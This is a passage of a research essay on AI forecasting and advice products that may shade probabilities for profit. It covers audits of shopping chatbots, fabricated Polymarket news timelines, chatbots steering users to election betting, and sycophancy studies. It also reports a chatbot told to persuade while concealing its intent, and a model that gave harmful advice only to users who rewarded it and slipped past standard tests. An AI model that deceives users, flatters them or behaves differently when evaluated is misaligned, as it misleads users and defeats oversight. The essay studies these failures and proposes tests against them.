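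Hasani Balyani and colleagues emphasise how much a client can learn from the messages. A client who knows the bias can subtract 0.12 from a message of 0.62 and recover the true number, 0.50. But a client who trusts the adviser will choose 0.62, which is what the adviser wants. Adding the bias to the true number is shading by the definition used for forecasts, though most messages were bare numbers and could be read as recommendations rather than statements of fact.

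As in the savings example, the trusting client is still better off on average than she would be with a strategic adviser. At this bias, her average squared error is 0.014 instead of 0.035.

Some of the models could behave strategically when the researchers told them how many ranges the theory allowed. With that hint, the four reasoning models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did.

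The reasoning models didn't use vagueness unprompted, but this is weak evidence of honesty because vagueness wouldn't have helped them. The simulated client learned from each model's past messages how to correct for its exaggeration, so vagueness would only have made her choices less accurate and lowered the model's score. The benchmark therefore can't show what these models would do if they benefited from being vague.

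### What consumer assistants recommend

In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) examined the advice that ordinary users get. They took 117 shopping questions that people had asked chatbots. In September 2026 they put each question three times to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, through the web pages that consumers in the Netherlands use.

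When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of its answers. Gemini did this in 7% and AI Overviews in 2%. ChatGPT also called a product "the best" in 73% of answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews. The assistants named a "best" product in some attempts but not in others for between 27% and 40% of questions, depending on the assistant.

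The audit shows that assistants differ in how strongly they push a choice, but it doesn't show that anyone paid for that choice. The researchers didn't compare products whose makers advertised with similar products whose makers didn't. They also used ChatGPT without logging in, whereas OpenAI had launched its ads for logged-in users. The changes in recommendations could come from randomness in the model or its web searches. The audit is therefore not evidence for or against OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers.

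Money can also affect answers through the sources an assistant uses. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google have agreements for access to Reddit, and that OpenAI also has an agreement with the publisher Axel Springer. In their audit, ChatGPT and Gemini had on average only 5.4% of their cited websites in common when answering the same question. But the audit can't show how much of this difference comes from contracts rather than from how each company's search works.

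It does show why researchers should test the product that consumers use. The researchers sent each question both to the consumer assistant and to the version that the company sells to software developers. The two versions shared only 12% of their cited websites for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini. Experiments on developer versions, such as the ones with sponsored flights, may therefore be a poor guide to what consumers see.

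Another possible bias benefits AI companies as a group. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for their top five suggestions on what to study, which career to pursue, what to invest in and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and was usually first. It was in almost every list about studies and start-ups, but in only 41% of those about investments. Nobody knows what the right share would be, so this alone doesn't show a bias.

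The salary estimates are better evidence because the researchers could compare them with official American records. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched non-AI jobs. The researchers then changed the job title and kept the location, industry and other details the same. An AI title raised the estimate by 10.2%, although the AI jobs in these pairs actually paid 2.7% more.

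All 11 models overestimated salaries in AI more than other salaries. A student who relies on these estimates may overrate a career in AI, which would suit the companies that sell AI. But no single company's contracts are likely to explain the pattern, since it appears in every model, including seven that anyone can download and run. The models may have learned it from enthusiastic writing about AI. Evidence of a paid motive would have to be more specific, such as each company's model favouring its own products or those of its paying partners over equally good rivals.

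### When does advertising make answers worse?

Advertising can also change how good an assistant a company chooses to provide. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models one company that sets the quality, price and amount of advertising for each of its plans. In the model, customers differ in how much they value quality. Better answers cost more to produce but make the ads more valuable.

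The model assumes that ads make an assistant less useful to its users. This could happen because a sponsor influences the answers, or because users trust the assistant less and tell it less about themselves. The paper doesn't measure how large this effect is for any real product.

If the company earns money only from subscriptions, it offers nothing useful to the customers who value quality least. When customers' valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, it excludes the lower half. It could sell these people a cheap plan, but some of its better-paying customers would switch to it. Advertising revenue can make the cheap plan worthwhile anyway, which gives a useful assistant to some people who would otherwise have none.

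People on plans with some advertising, but less than the maximum, get lower-quality answers than they would without ads. The company lowers quality because ads make these users less willing to pay for better answers, and the extra advertising revenue doesn't make up for this.

Ads on a cheaper plan also hurt subscribers to the ad-free plan, because the company can charge them more for the same service. Suppose a subscriber values the ad-free plan at $30 a month and the cheaper plan at $18. If the cheaper plan costs $8, it would leave her $10 better off, so the company can charge at most $20 for the ad-free plan. If ads reduce the cheaper plan's value to her to $14, it would leave her only $6 better off, and the company can charge up to $24.

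Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on advertising can be better for users overall than a ban or no limit, because it preserves some of the revenue that pays for better answers. Cheaper computing can also lead the company to improve its answers and show fewer ads.

The company in this model has no rivals, so the results don't show whether competition for subscribers protects quality. An ad-free competitor should help, because the subscriber facing a $24 price could switch to it. A rival also gives a company a reason not to let its cheaper plan get too bad. But users will leave only over problems they notice, such as a limit on messages or a poor answer to a question they know something about. A passenger whose assistant recommends the $1,200 flight may never find out about the $600 one.

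## Are AI prediction products shaded, and how could an outsider tell?

AI prediction products should be easier to audit than shopping assistants, because anyone can check a forecast once the outcome is known, while a passenger who overpays for a flight may never learn about the cheaper one. Even so, there is no good public evidence on whether any of these products shades its probabilities for profit. Some of the companies have a reason to mislead users, and at least one has shown users invented news, but nobody appears to have published a test linking the invented news to that incentive.

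### Who pays for AI predictions?

Firms that sell forecasts to businesses have the least obvious reason to shade them. FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen build systems that take an AI model through a long research process before it gives a probability. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance, while Preseen's system gave 8.8%. FutureSearch's forecast used $8 of credits, and the firm would have charged the same for any other probability. But a manager who orders a forecast about her own project may prefer to return to a firm that gives it a 70% chance of success than to one that gives it 40%.

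AI forecasting systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professionals from the forecasting website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

Of these companies, FutureSearch has the most extensive public record. It documents its forecasts for the companies in the S&P 500 and the performance of a simulated portfolio based on them. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) gives Mantic's average scores on 200 test questions. Lightning Rod, which sells its own forecasting model, reports scores on Polymarket questions that it selected for being about "high-impact events".

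Public tournaments are a better check, because entrants submit their forecasts in advance and someone else scores them. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the company came third in Metaculus's spring 2026 cup. But tournament results are not a complete, time-stamped record of what paying customers were shown, and a company could enter one system and sell another.

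Betting tips are usually sold by subscription. *Sports Betting Goes Agentic* describes Monster.bet, whose chatbot costs $77 a month, and Rithmm, which charges from $30 and lets users build their own prediction models. A Monster.bet customer who stakes $500 a month must make a 15% profit on her bets to pay for the tips, so the service depends on customers who expect to win a lot. The article mentions a feature that tracks the user's own bets, but no public record of all the chatbot's picks.

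FanDuel has a stronger conflict of interest, because it takes the other side of its customers' bets. In its *T1 2026 Sports Wagering Report* (2026), the company told the Massachusetts regulator that its assistant, AceAI, supplies statistics and turns requests into betting slips but does not recommend bets. If so, AceAI makes no forecasts that FanDuel could shade. But it does build parlays on request, such as a touchdown by Lamar Jackson plus six assists by Jayson Tatum, an example from the Daily Racing Form. Parlays have high margins, so FanDuel can profit from making them easier to build even if every statistic is correct. A useful test would be to check whether customers switch to parlays after they start using AceAI, but only FanDuel has that data.

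### Invented news on Polymarket

Polymarket displays AI-written news timelines below its prices. For CJR's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026), researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism downloaded the timelines from 152 markets with at least $1 million at stake. According to one of the more than 65,000 entries, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running for president in 2028. She had not announced a run, and the Associated Press (AP) story that the entry cited did not exist. The researchers sent the AP 353 web addresses from the timelines, and it confirmed that none was a real AP story.

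Another entry credited the Financial Times with reporting that America and Iran had reached a deal. The newspaper had reported only that they were "edging closer" to one, and the entry's link led to a website in a pro-Russian influence network.

CJR calls the timelines "saturated" with such errors but gives no overall error rate. If each false AP address appeared once, about one entry in 185 would contain one, not counting other kinds of mistakes.

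These errors don't show that Polymarket wanted false news to increase trading, although exciting false news could. The errors had no consistent direction. Six weeks after announcing Ocasio-Cortez's campaign, the timeline reported that a fundraising shortfall had made her price collapse. It also reported that Josh Shapiro lost a re-election bid in July 2025 and won it that September. The entries explain price movements, and a model asked for an explanation may simply invent a cause when it can't find one. To make a case for shading, a researcher would need to show that false entries increased trading and that Polymarket kept the feature for that reason. Polymarket labels the timelines as experimental and "not trading advice", and it did not answer CJR's questions.

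An advertisement that Polymarket ran shortly before New York's mayoral election in November 2025 is more troubling. In it, Polymarket showed an AI-generated image of a tearful Zohran Mamdani and said his odds had collapsed. According to The Intercept's *These Apps Let You Bet on Deportations and Famine*, Polymarket's own market showed no collapse. Advertising something different from its own number is close to deliberate shading. The Intercept could not establish whether the aim was to attract bets or to discourage Mamdani's voters.

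### Chatbots that link to betting markets

Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, tested five chatbots from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and xAI ten times each. Posing as an Austin resident, they told each chatbot they wanted to bet $100 on the Texas Senate race and asked for the odds and where to place the bet.

In 48 of the 50 runs, the chatbot directed the user to a prediction market, usually Kalshi or Polymarket, and all five chatbots gave direct links. In 37 runs, it presented the market as a lawful way to bet. Texas law makes betting on elections a crime, although it is unsettled whether federal law overrides this for prediction markets. The chatbots had information about the ban, since they mentioned it every time the researchers asked about it in a separate conversation, but fewer than half mentioned it when asked where to bet.

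Kalshi and Polymarket have announced partnerships to supply data to Google, Perplexity and Grok, xAI's chatbot, but these don't seem to explain the results. Prem and Kshirsagar name no such partnership for OpenAI or Anthropic, yet those companies' chatbots sent the user to a market in at least 18 of their 20 runs, since only two of all 50 runs failed to do so. The user had also asked where to bet, so a chatbot that answered the question would name a market whether or not anyone paid for it. The test shows a weak safeguard, but it doesn't show shading for profit. It would be better evidence of commercial motives if the user had asked only about the candidates' chances and the partners' chatbots had brought up betting more often than the others.

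### What an exchange earns from a trade

On Kalshi, the fee for accepting an offer is

0.07 × P × (1 − P)

dollars per contract, where P is the contract's price in dollars. People who post offers paid nothing until after April 2025, and now pay about a quarter as much, according to River Markets, a trading site. It points out that long shots cost less to trade than coin flips. That is true per contract, but a dollar buys many more cheap contracts than expensive ones, so per dollar staked the fee is highest on long shots:

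| Contract price | Fee per contract | Fee per $100 staked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 0.63 cents | $6.30 |
| 50 cents | 1.75 cents | $3.50 |
| 90 cents | 0.63 cents | $0.70 |

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) puts the average at 1.2 to 1.3 cents per contract.

An exchange that earns a fee on every trade has a different reason to shade forecasts than a bookmaker does. Suppose a contract on the Bengals costs 60 cents and a fan thinks they have a 60% chance of winning, so she has no reason to trade. If the exchange's AI assistant tells her the chance is 70%, she may buy the contract, and if it tells her 50%, she may bet against the team. The exchange collects 1.68 cents per contract either way. Its assistant could exaggerate each user's existing leaning, and the errors might cancel out on average.

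In Bürgi and colleagues' Kalshi data, which run to April 2025, people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money. The average return on a contract was −31.5% for takers, who accept offers, and −9.6% for makers, who post them.

The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) estimates that takers lost $583.5 million between July 2021 and May 2026, or about 1.8% of the $32 billion they traded. That is a smaller percentage loss than Bürgi and colleagues found, probably in large part because they give every contract equal weight, which makes cheap long shots count for a lot, while the institute adds up dollars. The institute also treats all takers as ordinary users, although professionals accept offers too.

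Much of the money users lose goes to the traders on the other side of their bets. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, examined 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that people systematically bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no". These bets help professional market makers, who continuously post offers, cover their losses to better-informed traders. The Roosevelt Institute notes that users might be trading against Kalshi's own trading arm, so Kalshi may share in these profits. None of these studies shows that Kalshi caused the users' mistakes.

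### How many results would a test need?

The obvious way to look for shading is to compare forecasts with results. If an app adds three points to every probability, the teams to which it gives a 50% chance will win only 47% of the time. But each game ends in a win or a loss, so luck hides small differences. The number of independent observations needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²,

where *d* is the shift to detect and *s* is the standard deviation of a single observation, a measure of how much it varies by chance. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a shift that is really there (its "power"). For an event with probability *p*, *s* is √(p(1 − p)), or 50 percentage points when *p* is 0.5. A three-point shift therefore takes

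7.84 × (50 / 3)² ≈ 2,200

resolved forecasts. The same formula gives the other figures below.

| Evidence | Standard deviation | Shift to detect | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of events near 50% | 50 points | 3 points | about 2,200 |
| Results of events near 50% | 50 points | 0.55 points | about 65,000 |
| Results of events near 5% | 22 points | 3 points | about 410 |
| Differences between paired answers | 5 points | 3 points | about 22 |

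A distortion can be very profitable over millions of bets and still be almost impossible to detect from game results. The second row shows the 0.55-percentage-point shift behind Levitt's 23% profit gain, which leaves bettors winning 49.45% of the time. Detecting it with one bet on each of the NFL's 272 regular-season games would take almost 240 seasons. Adding thousands of customers' bets on the same game wouldn't help much, because they all depend on one result.

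Large numbers of AI forecasts don't necessarily solve this. Mantic made 100,000 forecasts of revenue and earnings for S&P 500 companies under 50 scenarios, assuming first that each scenario happens and then that it doesn't. Only one of those assumptions can come true, so at least half of the forecasts can never be checked. A single recession would also make many of the others wrong in the same direction.

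### Asking the same question twice

An outsider can test for shading by asking the product for the same probability twice and changing only something about the user. The test doesn't depend on the outcome of the game, so luck doesn't affect it and there is no need to wait for the result. If the differences within pairs typically vary by 5 points, 22 pairs are enough to detect an average shift of 3 points, or 24 after allowing for the small sample.

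A paired-prompt test of the betting app could vary three things:

- **Hope:** the user supports the Bengals or supports their opponents.
- **Stake:** she is about to bet $200 or is only curious.
- **Value to the provider:** she could open an account with the app's partner bookmaker, which would earn the app a commission, or she lives where the bookmaker doesn't operate.

None of these affects the game, so an honest probability should stay the same. The researcher would use a different game for each set of questions, ask the questions in a set at nearly the same time from separate accounts, and repeat each question to average out the model's random variation.

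If the app gives supporters of both teams higher chances for their own side, it is sycophantic. That is only weak evidence that it shades its predictions for profit, since ordinary training on user approval can produce the same result. Stronger evidence would be a gap between the two supporters' forecasts that widens when a bet would earn the app a commission. Testing for this means comparing the gap with a commission to the gap without one, which doubles the variance. Detecting a three-point widening would take about 44 sets of four questions, or roughly three weeks of NFL games.

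The test can't detect shading that is the same for every user. An app that overstated every long shot's chances by three percentage points would pass. Comparing the app's probabilities with market prices would help, since prices vary much less than results do, but the prices may themselves be wrong about long shots.

Experiments have tested part of this. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) gave models right and wrong suggestions from users who sounded more or less confident, on tasks that included forecasting how conversations would turn out. The user's confidence strongly influenced how sycophancy affected the models' answers and stated certainty.

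It isn't always wrong for a model to change its estimate in this way. A user who says that the Bengals will win may have heard that an injured player has recovered. *BASIL* (2025) therefore compares three versions of a question, in which nobody states a belief, a third party states one, or the user does. It measures the change in log odds, so a move from 60% to 70% counts as

ln(0.7 / 0.3) − ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.44.

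If a model shifts its answer further toward a user's belief than toward the same belief held by an equally knowledgeable stranger, the extra shift is hard to justify as learning from evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also finds that models shift further when a source seems more reliable. It defines factual sycophancy as shifting further than the evidence justifies, but notes that in ordinary conversation it is usually unknown how far a model should shift.

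The proposed test therefore changes what the user hopes for instead of what she believes. Her hope is hardly evidence about the game, so the forecast should barely change. These experiments varied the user's view, not how much she was worth to the provider, so they can show sycophancy but not a profit motive.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

Some errors are detectable without a second user or a result. If an app gives the Bengals a 60% chance and their opponents 50%, the total is 110%, so at least one number must be too high. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten checks of this kind. They measured each contradiction by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. If it gives an event probability *a* and the opposite event probability *b*, this is

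−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

The result is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. It is about 0.01 when they are 0.6 and 0.5, and the researchers set this value as the threshold for failure.

On questions from forecasting websites, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, gave inconsistent forecasts for an event and its opposite in 58% of checks, and for two wordings of the same question in 56%. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that contradictions can be common without any motive to mislead.

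The checks can give an early indication of accuracy when results are years away. Across the forecasters in the study, failures on one check of conditional probabilities correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score, where higher scores are worse. But a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several checks, and correcting a model's answers to satisfy one check didn't reliably make its forecasts more accurate.

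The same conditional check could be useful for parlays. Suppose the app gives the Bengals a 60% chance of winning and, if they win, a 50% chance that their quarterback throws three touchdowns. The chance of both is 30%. If the app gives 40% for the parlay, its numbers can't all be right. Random errors should make parlays look too good about as often as too bad, so it would be suspicious if an app that earns more from parlays consistently made them look too good. A careful provider could still pass every check by shading all its numbers together, for example by giving the Bengals 80% and their opponents 20%.

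### Can a published record mislead?

Companies often test forecasters on past events, because waiting for new ones takes months or years. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* how answers can leak into such tests. For example, a question from 2021 might ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster that knows it is being tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because the question is already settled and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In one set of questions, at least 10% were easy to answer this way.

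Web searches can leak answers too. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" and allowed only results from before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although the date became famous only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. FutureSearch's benchmark, BTF-3, has 2,386 past questions and gives forecasters a frozen copy of web pages instead of live searches. FutureSearch's own system ranks first in the results it reports. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page lists the scores but takes them from FutureSearch, so it is not an independent check.

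A model can score well even on a leak-free test by copying the market price, in which case customers are paying for a number they could get free. Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring how much a forecaster improves on the crowd. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) made a similar comparison on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. Its system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the system's forecasts with the market's was more accurate than using the market alone, so the system had added information.

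Competitions can also reward gambling. If many questions depend on who wins an election, a forecaster that treats one candidate's victory as certain has a better chance of finishing first than one that reports its uncertainty. One contest winner admitted structuring answers "to maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each as accurate as possible.

A low Brier score can mean only that the questions were easy. Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* reports a study by Kalshi's own researchers in which its markets scored 0.02 just before closing and about 0.09 three months earlier. Honest forecasts of events with a 2% chance would also average 0.02. About two-thirds of the prices in Bürgi and colleagues' data were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents, which suggests that many outcomes were nearly settled.

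Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that such flaws inflated any published result. But small choices can change a ranking. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a test on 177 past questions in which an AI system scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952 (lower is better). Only the AI system's probabilities had been statistically adjusted. Without the adjustment, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

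Companies can also publicise only their successes. If a company tries 20 worthless strategies, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look better than luck at the usual 5% threshold. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. With fair bets, the chance of doing this by luck is at most 1 in 57,000, so the result is impressive unless a great many people tried. Even if the system can make money for its owner, that doesn't show that the company gives customers its best estimates.

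Finally, a product may behave differently when someone is testing it, even if nobody planned to fool auditors. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, standard tests missed a model that gave harmful advice only to the few users who rewarded it. Prem and Kshirsagar used the free chatbots that consumers use and spread their questions over several days, which makes a test harder to recognise. But they also used accounts with no history. This is sensible for comparing chatbots, but it makes shading hard to find, because a provider that adjusts its forecasts to what each user is worth would have little information about the user. An auditor would need accounts with real betting histories, or copies of what real customers saw.

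Outsiders can also lose easy access to data on the results. While the Roosevelt Institute was studying Kalshi's trades, Dune, the company's data partner, closed its detailed public tables and later offered the information for $40,000. The closure came two days after the sports business site Sportico used the data to report that Kalshi's customers had lost $117 million on parlays in 2026. Dune denies a connection. Kalshi still provides trading data through its own interface, but there is too much for an ordinary computer to process easily.

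## What would make providers answer for their predictions?

Catching a provider that shades its forecasts doesn't stop it if it still profits from shading, so a remedy has to raise the cost of shading or reduce the profit.

### Charging for inaccuracy

The most direct remedy is a fee based on the Brier score. Suppose shading earns a provider *k* dollars per unit of probability, and its contract charges it *b* dollars times the forecast's Brier score. Shading by *s* raises the expected score by *s*², so the provider's expected profit from shading is

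ks − bs².

Each further step of shading brings in *k* per unit and costs 2*bs*. Profit peaks where the two are equal, at

s = k / (2b).

When *k* is 20 and *b* is 100, the provider's best shading is 0.10, so it displays 0.7 for the Bengals instead of 0.6. Doubling *b* to 200 halves the best shading to 0.05.

| Displayed chance (honest estimate 0.6) | Earned by shading | Profit after the fee, b = 100 | Profit after the fee, b = 200 |
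|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| 0.65 | $1.00 | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| 0.70 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| 0.80 | $4.00 | $0.00 | −$4.00 |

No fee of this kind removes shading completely, because shading a forecast very slightly adds almost nothing to the expected fee. Limiting the shading to one percentage point would take a *b* of $1,000. An honest forecast of 0.6 would then cost the provider $160 if the Bengals won and $360 if they lost. These differences mostly average out over hundreds of games, but a small company might not survive the first few weeks. But if the provider had no stake in the forecast, *k* would be zero and even a tiny fee would make an honest forecast its best choice.

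The same trade-off can arise in training. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly*, an essay on how AI may affect what people believe, warns that a company might train a system on something like its profits without realising that this could bias the system. Training on a mixture of revenue and Brier scores would push the model towards the same compromise of *k*/(2*b*), even if nobody at the company had calculated it.

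A plain Brier fee also encourages providers to avoid hard questions. With *b* at 100, an honest forecast of 0.5 costs the provider $25 on average, while an honest forecast of 0.95 costs $4.75. One solution is to charge only for the difference between the provider's score and the market's score on the same question. The provider can't change the market's score by changing its own forecast, so an honest forecast still gives it the lowest expected fee. A provider that copies the market earns no bonus.

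Slow outcomes are harder to deal with. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year will treat a fee due in ten years as if it were 39% as large, which would raise the best shading in the example from 0.10 to 0.26. The company may also have closed by then, although a deposit would ensure the money was still there.

The fee doesn't work for advice that has no outcome to score. A user who asks whether to leave her job can't observe how life would have gone if she had stayed. An adviser could attach forecasts to the recommendation, such as the chance that her new employer will cut staff within a year, and accept a fee on those. But it could make every forecast honestly and still recommend whatever pays the adviser most.

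A business that buys forecasts could write such a fee into its contract. A fan who pays $30 a month for betting tips lacks the bargaining power to do that, so a regulator would probably have to require the fee.

### Records that outsiders can check

A provider's reputation can partly substitute for a fee if people can see how its past forecasts turned out. Forethought imagines software that shows the track record of any person or organisation in a few clicks. It also imagines public tests that compare AI systems on "epistemic virtue", meaning honesty and care about what is true. A paired-prompt test could be one of these public tests.

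A useful record has to be complete and time-stamped. A company can keep such a record without giving away forecasts that customers pay for. Before a game, it publishes a short code computed from its forecast and a random number. Afterwards it reveals both, so anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches. If the company changed its forecast from 0.8 to 0.6 after the result, the codes would differ.

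The code proves when the company made the forecast, but not that the record is complete. A company could publish codes for two opposite forecasts and reveal only the correct one. To prevent this, the company could number its forecasts and give each customer a numbered receipt, which an auditor could check against the record. Receipts would also show whether the app gave supporters of the two teams different forecasts. Companies could still improve their average scores by adding thousands of easy questions or updating forecasts minutes before the result, so the scoring rules have to fix the questions and the times in advance.

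Storing forecasts is cheap, but someone has to pay to check them. A single fan gains too little from an audit to buy one, and a competitor that exposes the whole industry's errors may just lead customers to stop buying. Paying the auditor out of licence fees would spread the cost across the industry. If each provider chose and paid its own auditor, the auditor would have the same kind of conflict of interest that the record was meant to expose.

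The main objection is that customers may not act on a record. Showing bettors their own past results did not make them less optimistic about future bets. Forethought adds that in many areas it is hard to say what good reasoning looks like, so people may trust a rating tool too much or too little, and that an early but flawed tool may be hard to replace. These objections are weaker for sports forecasts, where the results are clear and one journalist or regulator can check the record for everybody.

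### Does disclosing the conflict help?

Disclosure is the usual remedy, and it is cheaper than the other two. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes it. The idea is that a user who knows the app earns 30% of her losses will trust it less, so the app will profit less from shading its predictions.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, showed that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. Cain gives the full results in a dissertation of the same name. Students estimated the value of the coins in six jars after seeing them for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers who had examined the jars closely gave the students written suggestions. All the students earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers did too, but others earned more if the students'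 estimates were too high, and the experimenters told only some of the students about this conflict. On average the jars held $18.16.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
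| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00. The gap between suggestions and estimates widened by only about $2.50, so the warned estimators didn't discount the advice enough. They made significantly larger errors than those who didn't know about the conflict, although the fall in their earnings was not quite statistically significant.

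The jars were a flawed test because students tended to underestimate them. Inflated advice was therefore often closer to the truth, and a sceptical estimator could go wrong by discounting it. Cain ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 on average, and those who had to disclose it suggested $255,394. This time, estimators who were warned discounted the advice significantly, and in the right direction, but disclosure affected earnings much as it had in the first experiment.

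Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect clients to discount what they hear, or because they feel freer to mislead people who "have been warned". The second explanation presumably doesn't apply to an AI model, but a company could reproduce the first effect by accident. If warned users discount an app's forecasts, versions that exaggerate more will sell more bets, and a company that chooses versions by their sales will keep them.

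Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review later experiments in which disclosure did reduce bias because clients got feedback on their advisers, could punish them, or dealt with advisers who worked under a norm of putting clients first. They object that the advisers in these studies were plainly lying, for example by giving a number outside a range they knew to be correct. Outside the laboratory, a biased adviser can usually claim to have made an honest mistake.

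Cain is defending his own results here, but the objection applies especially to probabilities, because a single game can't prove that a forecast of 0.8 was a lie. A long record could, so disclosure may work better alongside one. But reputation alone may not be enough. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, which reports another experiment with coin jars, found that mandatory disclosure could make the problem worse even when advisers had reputations to protect.

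### Warnings on AI advice

Disclosure has a mixed record with AI too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 frequent readers use either a search engine or a chatbot to choose an e-book to receive. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored in their own records and, in some conditions, told the chatbot to persuade people to pick those books.

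| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| High in the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades but conceals its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels together lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The true effect could range from nothing to a fall of about 12 points. Participants also had little reason to avoid the sponsored books, which were on average no worse than the others. A passenger who sees the same label on a flight that costs $600 more might pay closer attention.

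A more detailed disclosure worked better in a political experiment. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for one side. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without any label, and by 13.1 when a prominent label told people they were talking to an AI, which nearly everyone already knew. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim, support rose by only 6.3 points.

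The study can't show which part of the disclosure mattered. People may have learned from the instructions how the chatbot would try to influence them, and so known what to discount. In a betting app, the equivalent would be a notice that the app earns 30% of the user's losses and that its owner has told it to promote parlays. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that such a notice depends on what the company reports, and argue that it should be binding and open to audit. The notice would also miss shading that emerged from training, because nobody wrote it into the instructions.

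Warnings about flattery seem to change what people think of an assistant more than what they do with its advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real personal conflict. When a banner said that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, people trusted it slightly less and were less inclined to return. The banner didn't significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The title is a little too strong, because the results don't rule out a small effect on how right people felt. A company that added such a banner could lose some return visits while its users remained almost as misled.

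Some commercial influence can't be labelled because it doesn't appear as a distinct part of the answer. Qiu and Mei give the example of an answer about retirement that favours active fund management without naming a fund. An AI agent that books travel could also query Expedia but not Booking.com, so the user never sees Booking.com's offers. Qiu and Mei argue that outsiders should be able to detect a commercial influence, estimate how the answer would have differed without it, and contest it. For outsiders to make that estimate, the company would have to keep a version of the assistant unaffected by payments and let an auditor compare the two versions.

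### Can a company owe its users loyalty?

Lawyers and doctors are fiduciaries, so the law requires them to act in their clients' interests. A client can sue a disloyal lawyer instead of guessing how far to discount the lawyer's advice. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that online companies that collect people's data and invite their trust should have similar duties. He and Jonathan Zittrain gave the example of a map service that sends a driver past a pancake restaurant because the chain paid for the detour.

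Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company that makes its money by exploiting users' data and attention can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders, to whom its directors already owe duties. They also feared that the fiduciary proposal would make dominant companies look respectable and distract from stronger remedies, such as breaking them up. Balkin replies that directors have to obey the law while they pursue profit, so a legal duty to users would come first.

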